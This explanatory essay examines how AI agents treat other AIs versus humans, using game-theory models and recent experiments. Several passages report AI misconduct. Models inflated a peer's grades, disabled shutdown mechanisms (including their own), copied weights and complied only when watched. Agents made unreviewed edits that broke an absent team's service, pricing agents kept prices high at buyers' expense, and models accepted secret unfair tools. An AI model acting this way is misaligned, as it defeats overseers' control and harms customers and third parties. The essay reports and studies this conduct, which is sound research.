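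A person who spots a mistake might have trouble correcting a group of AIs. In a classic study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people were far less likely to follow a wrong majority when one other participant gave the right answer. The models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one dissenter from another group gave the right answer. Averaged over the three kinds of label, the rate rose from 16.7% without a dissenter to 21.4% with one. The increase was smallest when the dissenter was human and the majority were AIs.

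These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The models then followed an unlabeled majority 6.7% of the time, down from 13.3%, and who was in the majority hardly mattered. Many current agents reason before they act, so the bias may be small in the most capable ones. It could last longer in cheap models that answer immediately, which companies may prefer for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting complaints.

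### Names and writing style

Labels can also divide AIs from one another. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families into two games. The agents had to agree on a leader in one game and on whom to remove in the other. The agents succeeded or failed together, and none gained by supporting its own family.

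The researchers then clustered the agents by which ones came to agree, and scored how closely the clusters matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). When agents couldn't see one another's family, the score never exceeded 0.08. With the labels visible, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leader game and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game. When the researchers shuffled the labels, agents mostly clustered by the false labels, not the models they ran on. Using color names as labels had the same effect. Across the games, groups with labels took about 30% more rounds to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

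Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels, but this probably wouldn't work as well for humans. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents treated the other group fairly because they believed its members were human, so hiding who was human could remove that protection as well as the division between the groups.

Differences in writing style also remain when labels are hidden. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models favor text written by language models. If so, a person who writes a job application unaided could lose out to someone who used AI, even if the model reading the applications isn't told which is which. Other researchers disagree about why models prefer their own writing. Models may recognize it, or text that resembles their own output may be more familiar. The second explanation involves no loyalty, but the unaided applicant would be no better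 off. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, though, similarity of style was far too weak to explain how the groups split.

### Protecting other models from deletion

The most widely reported experiment tested whether models would act against instructions to benefit another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave eight models routine jobs at an invented company. One job was to grade another AI's work, knowing that an honest grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. Another was to clear files from a server that held the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The instructions did not mention protecting anyone. The model's only information about the other AI was that it existed and how the two had worked together before.

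Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed orders only when they thought someone was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other AI, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly and call the shutdown unethical. Models also protected AIs that had been uncooperative, though less often. The presence of another AI also made some models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when another AI was present and 1% when it was alone.

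Companies increasingly use AIs to check other AIs' work, so behavior like this could hide failures from the people in charge. Most objections concern its cause. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said the result was to be expected from models trained on human writing, since "humans are protective by default". Other critics thought the models might have realized they were being tested. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes what the models did, not a motive. Berkeley RDI, the institute behind the study, also calls the term a descriptive label in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

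The cause matters for humans even if the behavior is equally disruptive either way. If models side with other AIs because they are AIs, they should do less for a human colleague in the same position, but if they are imitating how people treat colleagues, they should protect humans too. Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn in April 2026 that the team had not yet tested this.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, repeated the main experiments with five of the original models and found the same general pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models in this part of the study, protection did not differ significantly between humans and AIs.

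This favors imitation, or a general reluctance to harm a colleague, over solidarity among AIs. But the replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so a single comparison can easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. The models also may not have treated being fired and being deleted as equally serious.

In almost all the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected the other AI, its written reasoning acknowledged that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification, which suggests that the models were not making careless mistakes. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did this less often than smaller ones. If that held for other families, more capable agents might be less of a problem, but even within Qwen3.5 the rates did not fall steadily with size.

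In every version of this experiment, the model's actions harmed the company that gave the instructions. A model can therefore be equally kind to human and AI colleagues and still undermine the people who oversee it. An inflated grade does the same damage to someone outside the company, such as a customer who depends on the graded work, whether a person or an AI received it.

Some models seem to care more about AIs like themselves. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven situations to see whether they acted as if other models could be helped or harmed. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration and was the most likely to support a subagent that expressed distress, though it did less when helping interfered with its other work. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than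 for other models. The study compared only how models treated other AIs, and a preference for one's own model family would leave out most other AIs as well as humans.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

If AIs were generally loyal to one another, they should at least help each other when they lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten agents tasks that required information held by different members. An agent could send information to another and still keep it. They instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximize the group's total revenue, but each agent's earnings depended only on the tasks it submitted itself. Sending information therefore neither raised nor lowered the sender's earnings.

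Agents that asked for what they needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% of this. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller and less capable o3-mini reached 50%. General ability had no clear relation to results across the eight models.

The researchers then made the software answer every request automatically, so that agents only had to ask and submit. o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, which shows that it could handle the tasks. When the software made the requests and agents had to answer them, o3 reached just 15%. It was failing mainly because it withheld information. The test is less clear for o3-mini, which fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the asking, although it had answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. Automatic requests may have changed how some models behaved as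 well as revealing how willing they were to share.

All ten agents in each group ran on the same model, which is close to the case of copies of one AI, where Hendrycks expected the most cooperation. But o3 did little to help its copies. A small payment for each piece of information sent got the reluctant models to share more. Hiding how many tasks the others had completed also helped some models, perhaps because the game then looked less like a contest.

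These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. They also aren't the models that protected other AIs most often, so the two experiments don't show the same model being loyal in one setting and unhelpful in another. But together the experiments make it unlikely that language models as a group have a built-in loyalty to other AIs. A plausible alternative is that models respond to what a situation resembles, such as saving a colleague's job or beating a rival.

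### How an early habit could last

If favoritism comes mainly from copying, later levels of it depend on what agents see first. Suppose AI agents on a trading site give other AIs 4 points more than they give humans, and each new batch of agents learns from the records of the last. If each batch shows 80% of the favoritism it has seen, the gap falls below half a point after ten batches. If each shows 120%, the gap reaches the maximum of 10 points after six. But if the first batch treats everyone equally, later batches have no favoritism to copy at either rate, and the gap stays at zero unless something else creates favoritism.

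Chen's results suggest that models differ in how strongly they favor their own group. After a history in which each group favored itself, several recent OpenAI models gave points away only to their own group. Favoritism would probably persist among agents like these and fade among agents like Claude Opus 5.5.

A model that starts out fair might not stay fair. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly among copies of itself, but it favored its own group once it saw others doing so. On a site where many companies' agents can read the same records, the first agents to treat humans worse could therefore lead other companies' agents to do the same, even ones that had behaved fairly in every test their developers ran.

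## What happens when insiders profit from outsiders' losses

AI agents that treat humans badly because they have seen others do it may gain nothing from it. They have a stronger reason to treat humans badly when they profit from humans' losses. Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries developed norms that benefited them but harmed others, and their case shows how such norms can develop without ill will.

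Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, argued that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that maximize their joint wealth. A group is close-knit when its members deal with one another continually, so that each knows enough about the others, and has enough power over them, to punish misconduct informally. Ellickson supported the claim with the rules whalers used when a whale harpooned by one ship broke loose and was caught by another. This happened often, and no court was near enough to decide who owned the whale. Whalers hunted in every ocean, but they were close-knit because they came from a few small ports, often met at sea and could ruin a dishonest captain's reputation at home.

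British whalers off Greenland followed the "fast-fish" rule, under which a crew owned a whale as long as a line connected it to their boat. This was easy to check, and it suited the slow, docile right whales there. Sperm whales swam faster, dived deeper and fought harder, so crews often had to cut the line. American whalers tended to use the "first-iron" rule instead, under which the first crew to harpoon a whale owned it as long as they stayed in fresh pursuit, even with no line attached. This left more room for argument, but it rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and let a crew harpoon several whales in a school before collecting any of them.

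Under the norms, whalers also paid people outside the industry whose help they needed. Finback whales sank when killed and washed up on Cape Cod days later. By custom the whaler kept the carcass and gave a small reward to whoever found it. People in other ports who might want to hunt whales in the future had no such help to offer, and the norms did nothing for them. Whalers killed so many whales that they had to keep moving to more remote seas.

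Ellickson gives two possible explanations for why the whalers' norms did not limit the catch. Limits would have required scientific knowledge of whale breeding and a way to monitor ships worldwide, which informal norms could not provide. But New Englanders may also have profited from killing whales quickly, since any whale they spared might have gone to new competitors from Japan or the southern United States. Other people's loss was a side effect of the hunt if the first explanation is right, but a source of the whalers' gain if the second is.

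Ellickson warns that a group's norms may cost outsiders more than they earn for its members. Suppose a slow hunt would bring the New Englanders 40 and later hunters 60, while a fast hunt would bring the New Englanders 50 and later hunters 10. A norm that maximizes the New Englanders' wealth favors the fast hunt, which earns them 10 more but costs the later hunters 50.

The historical evidence only partly supports Ellickson's account. Deal (2009), in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, agrees that whalers settled most disputes without courts or violence. But American whalers had already followed the first-iron rule when hunting bowheads and right whales in the North Atlantic, so they did not develop it to cope with sperm whales. The customs also weren't universal, and British judges and lawyers helped decide which of them prevailed. This weakens the claim that close-knit groups reliably find the norms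 that make them richest, but not the warning about outsiders, because an inherited or improvised norm can harm them just as much.

### When sellers cooperate, buyers pay

In the game between careful and careless agents, the website's owner was safest when the agents cooperated. But buyers are worse off when sellers cooperate, because the sellers can then all charge more.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies a simulated market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each seller sets the best price for itself given what the others charge, they all charge $1.33 and earn about 0.08 per round. If they act together as a monopoly would, they charge $2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But if one then cuts its price to $1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn only 0.08 each.

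In a single round, undercutting is therefore the better choice. When the game repeats, the other sellers can answer a price cut by charging $1.33 from then on. The seller that cut its price gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so it does better to keep its price high if

0.12 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.14

where δ is, as before, the weight it gives the next round. This holds when δ is above about 0.54. (The most profitable cut, to about $1.60, raises the threshold to about 0.56.) The inequality has the same form as the one for whether the fear of losing standing keeps an agent from harming an outsider. In that case punishment protected the outsider, but here it falls on the seller that offers buyers a better deal.

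Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Raising the price from $1.33 to $2.05 reduces buyers' welfare by about 0.66 per round, according to the standard formula Lee uses, while the four sellers together gain about 0.48. The difference comes from purchases that buyers give up because of the higher price.

Buyers are not complete outsiders, because undercutting is profitable only if they switch to the cheaper seller. But they can use this influence only if some seller cuts its price, and the threat of punishment discourages that.

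### From simple programs to language models

Sellers can reach high prices without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello put simple learning programs in a two-seller version of this market, where each program tried out prices and learned from its own profits. As Lee recounts, the programs settled on prices above the level that competition would produce. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, much as a human cartel might.

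Other economists have argued that some results like this arise because the programs stop trying alternatives too soon, not because they coordinate. But Lee cites evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German gas stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models in the same market. They told GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit and let them read recent results and their own earlier notes. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination, yet they soon charged prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the prompt affected how high prices went, and the agents often expressed concern in their notes about starting a price war.

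In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market that should be much harder on sellers. Two sellers offer identical products, and the cheaper one gets every sale. Most simple learning programs end up charging close to cost in this market, although some take hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

The results for language models depended on how the researchers set up the agents. "Full-record" agents read a record of past rounds, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round. When two of them competed, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. "Summary" agents saw a summary of their own results but not their rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they chose how often to charge each price on a list. When two summary agents competed, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95% of the gains.

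Bichler and colleagues changed the full-record setup step by step to see which differences mattered, using a market where the two products were not identical. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when agents had to choose from a list of prices, or choose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the increase above the competitive level, as did replacing the full record with a summary. With the complete summary setup, the increase was only 13% of what a monopoly would have added. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely.

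The agents' notes suggest why information mattered so much. When agents had full records and could see their rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival. They sometimes turned down a profitable price cut because it might lead the rival to lower prices later. When agents had summaries and could not see the rival's prices, only 3–6% of their notes discussed the rival, and they mostly looked for prices that had sold well. A model's notes may not give the real reasons for its choices, but here the notes changed along with the prices.

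However, hiding prices doesn't always protect buyers. In one run, a full-record agent competed with an agent that saw only a summary of its own results, not its rival's prices. The full-record agent kept returning to a high price, and the other agent learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive price of about 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36.

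Sellers may adopt language models even where prices stay low. When summary agents competed against simple learning programs, they took 71–72% of the profits by adapting faster and undercutting the programs' prices.

### Whether differences between agents protect buyers

Real sellers use different software, which could make it harder for them to keep prices high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents that ran versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. In their two-seller market, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

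| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 |
| A patient agent and one that values only the current round | $1.62 |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | $1.58 |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | $1.78 |
| Two agents that value only the current round | $1.47 |

An agent that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment, so its rival gains little by keeping its own price high. Unequal information matters because sellers can punish only the price cuts they notice. If sellers in Lee's market noticed a cut to $1.50 half the time, keeping the price high would be worthwhile only when δ was above 0.70, instead of above 0.54. A difference in model size had little effect on the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

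Adding sellers also seemed to help buyers, with prices falling to $1.63 for four sellers and $1.51 for five, although three sellers charged $2.00. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in a market with the same costs and demand. The $1.63 price is about 23% above that, roughly the same as the 22% markup for two patient sellers. But the four sellers' markup is a smaller share of the markup a monopoly would charge than the two patient sellers' markup is.

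Lee used small, cheap models from four providers to test whether mixing models from different companies would lower prices. The table shows some of the 11 combinations. A score of 0% means sellers earned only competitive profits, and 100% means they earned monopoly profits.

| Four sellers | Profit score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
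| All GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The average score was 31% for mixed markets and 40% for single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixtures with Gemini tended to score higher than you would expect from their members' single-model markets, and the market with all four models scored lower. But no individual mixture's difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

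In the GPT market, the agents let prices drift far above the monopoly level. So many buyers left that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and the remaining buyers paid more than a well-run cartel would have charged. Low profits therefore don't prove that agents are treating buyers well.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. An agent that keeps prices high for everyone can therefore earn less than the rivals that benefit from those prices.

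This could affect which pricing software spreads. If sellers copy the most successful rival in their own market, they will tend to switch to DeepSeek, and prices were fairly low when all four sellers used it. If they compare markets instead, they may switch to Claude, because sellers earn about 0.18 per round in all-Claude markets and 0.11 in all-DeepSeek markets. Buyers would then pay more. Neither Lee nor Keppo and colleagues let sellers change their software, so this remains a prediction.

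### Accepting an unfair advantage

Pricing agents may never consider whether they are treating buyers unfairly. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests what models do when told that an advantage is unfair.

The researchers used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players make claims about cards they have played face down, and the next player can challenge a claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. The researchers offered agents a private channel to one partner, or private hints about strategy to share with that partner. They told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

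Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. When the researchers offered the same tools without calling them unfair, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Several newer models also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A model's refusal may therefore depend on someone pointing out the harm, which a person offering such a tool has no reason to do. Explicitly mentioning ethical concerns reduced acceptance to 16% or less in all the larger models.

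The other players did worse when small models used the tools. In Liar's Bar, the scores of partners with a private channel rose from about 10 points per game to 32, largely because they agreed not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the other players' scores almost stopped growing.

These are games, though, and Liar's Bar rewards deception. The standard instructions also told agents to maximize their points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the private channel. The models might be more careful if real people stood to lose, but their willingness to accept an advantage they know is unfair is a bad sign for outsiders.

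Talking to other agents may also make models more willing to accept harm, even when they gain nothing from it. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable it would be to harm one person for the benefit of others. They did this alone and after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Groups were more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, with the odds of a higher rating rising by about 80%. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person and save several, did not change significantly.

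The benefits in these dilemmas went to other people, so the results don't show that groups become more selfish. Some models seemed to give less weight to moral rules in groups, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But a developer who tests a model only by itself could overestimate how strongly it will object to harming someone when it works with other models.

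### Favors that hurt someone else

Agents can also harm outsiders just by helping one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared set of files. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. The reviewer then became unavailable.

Suppose Alice needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns. Bob can make the change without breaking any access rule, but this skips review and may break a service that belongs to Dave, who isn't there. Agents in Bob's position got no reward for helping and never needed help in return, but they still did at least one such favor in 59% of the runs.

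The researchers designed some tasks so that the obvious way to help would break the absent team's service, while a safe alternative would help just as much. On these tasks, 43.7% of favors caused harm. The share varied between models and with the tasks they had seen earlier:

| Model | Favors that harmed the absent team |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52–70% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43–75% |
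| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0–1% |

Claude did favors less often than GPT or DeepSeek, but still on about 29% of tasks. It usually found the safe alternative, which suggests much of the harm came from not checking who else depended on a file.

With GPT, the researchers then tried telling agents which of their edits had broken something. The share of favors that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, even though the agents did more favors than before. Overall, agents harmed the absent team on about 18% of tasks, down from 34%. A penalty for causing harm worked about as well, reducing the figure to 17%, but the agents also helped each other less. (Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer did not make favors any safer, because file owners saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered.)

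Feedback worked without retraining the models, and the absent team didn't have to offer anything in return. The agents weren't trying to hurt the team, and a safe way to help was always available. In that respect they resemble the people in Halevy and colleagues' experiment, who helped their own group without hurting the other when they could.

### Which harm is harder to remove

A useful test is whether insiders could keep their gain if outsiders lost nothing. The safe change to Bob's file would have worked equally well for Alice, so she could have kept hers. But colluding sellers would lose their extra profit, because it comes from what buyers overpay. If the sellers in Lee's market returned to competitive prices, each would lose about 0.12 per round, or 60% of its profit.

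Harm is generally harder to stop when insiders profit from it. Telling colluding sellers how much buyers are losing gives them no reason to stop, unless they care about buyers. They also have a reason to hide the collusion and resist new rules, whereas agents that cause harm by accident may change as soon as they learn of it.

But agents that profit from harming outsiders may also have reason to betray one another. A seller in a cartel can earn more by undercutting the others, which benefits buyers. When harm is a side effect, there may be no such rivalry to protect the outsider. No agent would have earned more by sparing Dave's service, so the harm could continue until someone reported it.

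Some accidental harm is also hard to trace. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of requests to its servers, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation said this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries to its public database of facts timed out. Its staff had to work out where the requests were coming from. The agents had nothing to gain from an outage, and nothing in this account shows they were coordinating. The foundation and its donors still had to bear the cost.

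The agents on DseWiki didn't need to take up the moderator's evenings either, since a message board of their own would have served them just as well. Yet they showed little sign of considering whether they should be there. Lütje counted 537 revisions in which they discussed being shut down, but none in which they asked whether they had permission for what they were doing. According to Stanciuc, nobody detected their activity until late August, about two months after most of it had ended.

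## Whether humans can keep a say in which norms win

The moderator of DseWiki could do little to change how agents behaved there, but most people who deal with AI agents have more influence. People pay for the agents, train them and can switch them off. A company can replace all its agents in a day, and even the owner of a small website can refuse to sell data to an agent that offers too little. Humans are therefore insiders in most of their dealings with AIs, though their power varies. Whether they remain insiders depends on what they can get by bargaining and on whether agents follow the rules humans impose.

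### A bargain over 100

Economists often model bargaining with the Nash demand game. Suppose an agent wants the contents of a website, the owner wants payment, and a deal is worth 100 to the two of them together. Each names the share it wants. If the demands add up to more than 100, there is no deal and both get nothing. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, allow three demands, which give these results (the owner's share comes first):

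| | Agent demands 30 | Agent demands 50 | Agent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Owner demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Owner demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three conventions: an equal split, a 70-30 split favoring agents, and a 70-30 split favoring owners. Each lasts because anyone who departs from it alone gets less.

Suppose the equal split is the custom, but some agents begin to demand 70. An owner who keeps demanding 50 gets nothing from those agents. If they make up 40% of all agents, demanding 50 earns 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, the same as an owner can always get by demanding 30. Above 40%, owners do better to demand 30. Once they do, the remaining agents do better to demand 70 too.

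The 40% figure depends on how owners feel about risk and what they can get without a deal. An owner who values money by its square root, and so dislikes gambling on a larger share, accepts 30 once 23% of agents demand 70. Rasmusen reaches a similar conclusion with a different bargaining model, in which the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. An owner who can sell the data elsewhere for 20 if a deal fails keeps asking for more than 30 until 67% of agents demand 70. If the data would sell for more than 30 elsewhere, the convention that gives owners 30 can't last.

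How much each side knows about past deals also matters. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), Young applied his theory of conventions to two groups that divide something of value. Members of each group respond to a sample of past choices and sometimes make mistakes. If owners remember 10 deals and agents look up 30, four mistaken demands of 70 by agents can be enough to make an owner give way, because they make up 40% of what that owner remembers. Owners would have to make 12 such mistakes to have the same effect on an agent.

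It takes at least four mistakes to upset the equal split, three to upset the convention that favors owners and five to upset the one that favors agents. When mistakes are rare, agents therefore get 70 most of the time. If both sides remembered 10 deals, the minimums would be four, three and three, and the equal split would hold most of the time.

With many possible demands instead of three, the division that wins in the long run is close to the one that maximizes

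u(x)ᵃ × v(1 − x)ᵇ

where x is the agents' share, u and v measure how much agents and owners value what they get, and a and b are the fractions of past deals that agents and owners look at. If agents look at three times as many deals as owners, and both sides value money in proportion to its amount, agents end up with 75%.

AI agents have the advantage in this model because they can search long records of past deals, while most people remember only a few of their own. But owners could narrow the gap by pooling their records, perhaps through a trade association. An agent that sees only its last few deals would have no advantage.

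### Shares that depend on a label

Groups can end up with unequal shares even when they are equally cautious and well informed. Axtell and colleagues gave 100 simulated bargainers one of two meaningless tags, dark or light. Each bargainer remembered the demands and tags of its last 20 opponents, and chose its own demand at random 20% of the time.

In some runs, everyone came to split equally. In one run, each group split equally among its own members, but after 225 rounds dark bargainers were getting 70 from light ones. In another, light bargainers got 30 from dark ones and failed to settle on any custom among themselves. Early luck was the only difference between the groups. Dark bargainers demanded 70 because they expected light ones to give way, and light ones did so because they expected this demand.

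Equal sharing wins in the very long run if mistakes are rare, memories are long and the population is large. However, Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long an unequal custom between groups would last, because even with 10 bargainers of each type it almost never broke down. In a simpler version with 10 bargainers and no group labels, moving from constant disputes to equal sharing took about a million rounds when each bargainer remembered 18 opponents. A person will never make a million deals, but an agent making one every second would do so in under twelve days. AIs might therefore abandon an unfair custom among themselves fairly quickly, while a custom between AIs and humans could change only as fast as humans make deals.

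"Human" and "AI" would work as tags in the same way. The model does not predict which side would get 70, so early precedents could matter a great deal. Humans still write most of the terms on which AI agents trade, which gives them a chance to set the first customs.

### Being outnumbered

A group's size can also affect which norms win. Suppose 90% of the traders in a market are AIs, and traders meet at random. Then 90% of a human's deals are with AIs, but only 10% of an AI's deals are with humans. Humans therefore get nine times as much practice with the other group, and adapt to it faster.

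O'Connor (2017) shows in *The Cultural Red King Effect* that this can hurt the minority. Suppose people can demand 40, 50 or 60, and at first everyone chooses at random. Demanding 40 earns 40, demanding 50 earns 33 on average, and demanding 60 earns 20. Both groups therefore begin learning to demand 40, but the minority learns it sooner. Members of the majority then discover that they can get 60 from people who demand 40, and start demanding it. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced or more skilled.

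Bruner, who first described the effect, found it "exceptionally likely" that the minority would end up with the smaller share. O'Connor found that the effect grows stronger when people are risk-averse or prefer their own group. Existing customs that disadvantage a minority also make new ones more likely. There is also some evidence from people. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports statistically significant results from an experiment in which 112 people, divided into groups, repeatedly played a bargaining game.

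The effect depends on the demands available. If the options were 10, 50 and 90, these demands would initially earn an average of 10, 33 and 30, so fast learners would soon stop asking for 10. In O'Connor's three-demand game, the faster side has the advantage when the lowest demand is below 30% of the total.

### Being slow

Two groups can also differ in speed for reasons unrelated to their size. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied species that help each other but prefer different ways of dividing the benefits. They concluded that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share.

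In a simple version of the game, each side can insist on the arrangement it prefers or give way. If only one side insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both give way, each gets k. Suppose half of each population insists at first. Insisting then earns 1 on average, and giving way earns (k + 1)/2. If k is 1.5, giving way earns 1.25, so both sides start to give way, and the faster side does so first. The slower side then learns that it can insist. If k is 0.5, giving way earns only 0.75, and the faster side learns to insist first.

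O'Connor compares the slow side's advantage to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann likewise explain that evolving slowly makes it hard for a side to change course, which makes its threats credible.

The slowness of human law could be a strength in this kind of game, though people usually count it as a weakness in dealing with AI. An AI company that can retrain its agents in weeks would find it easier to adapt to a rule than to wait for the rule to change. But this works only if agents have to deal with humans to get what they want. Otherwise, humans who refused to adapt would get nothing.

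### Where the predictions conflict

If AIs both outnumber humans and adapt faster, the effects in these models oppose each other. When 90% of the population is AIs, each human gets nine times as much practice dealing with AIs as each AI gets dealing with humans, so humans adapt faster. But AIs may learn more from each deal, because copies of one model can share their records. They would have to learn nine times as much per deal to match humans' speed, and more than that to make humans the slower side.

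Results also differ between the short and the long run. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, added chance and rare mutations to Bergstrom and Lachmann's game. In their model, a larger population adapts more effectively because chance disturbs it less. When k is high, this hurts the larger population at first but helps it in the long run. The reverse is true when k is low. Shorter generations stop mattering in the long run, so AIs might gain no lasting advantage from a fast release schedule alone.

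Veller and colleagues find that adapting faster helps in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The contest over DseWiki's pages, where an agent planned around the order in which the moderator deleted them, was partly such a game.

| Situation | Models | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AIs look at more past deals than humans | Young | AIs |
| Humans are more cautious than AIs | Young; O'Connor | AIs |
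| Only a label separates the two sides | Axtell and colleagues | Whoever early luck favors |
| AIs outnumber humans and learn equally from each deal | Bruner; O'Connor | AIs, unless the lowest demand is very low |
| AIs adapt faster, and it pays for both sides to give way | Bergstrom and Lachmann | Humans in the short run |
| AIs adapt faster, and one side's gain is the other's loss | Veller and colleagues | AIs |

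Even these entries hold only if other things are equal. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can switch the advantage from one side to the other. Until someone measures which of these games people and AI agents are playing, the models don't justify a general prediction that humans will lose. They do suggest that owners with other buyers, good records and favorable early customs would do better than owners without them.

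### What a fine does

Humans can also try to set the rules themselves instead of bargaining over them. In the game between careful and careless agents, a careless agent always earns 3, while care earns 2 on average against a partner who is equally likely to do either. A fine of f reduces the careless agent's earnings to 3 − f, so the careful convention becomes risk-dominant when

2 > 3 − f, or f > 1

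In a population of 20, the fine changes the number of mistakes needed to undo each convention:

| Fine on careless agents | Share of careful agents above which care pays | Mistakes that undo the careful convention | Mistakes that undo the careless convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 37.5% | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 6 |

(With only 20 agents, the fine has to be slightly above 1.1 before the careful convention is the harder one to undo, because an agent can't be its own partner.)

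If carelessness also lets an agent take an amount r from the website's owner, the fine has to exceed 1 + r. The fine also has to be larger if the regulator often misses careless jobs. If it catches only one in ten, each fine has to exceed 10, because the agent's earnings depend only on the average fine.

A fine that makes care risk-dominant may still change little for a long time. With a fine of 2 and a 1% mistake rate, it would take about 29 million rounds for six agents in a careless population of 20 to turn careful by mistake in the same round. Fines of this size are better at protecting a good convention than at replacing a bad one. A fine above 3 works much faster, because care is then the better choice whatever other agents do.

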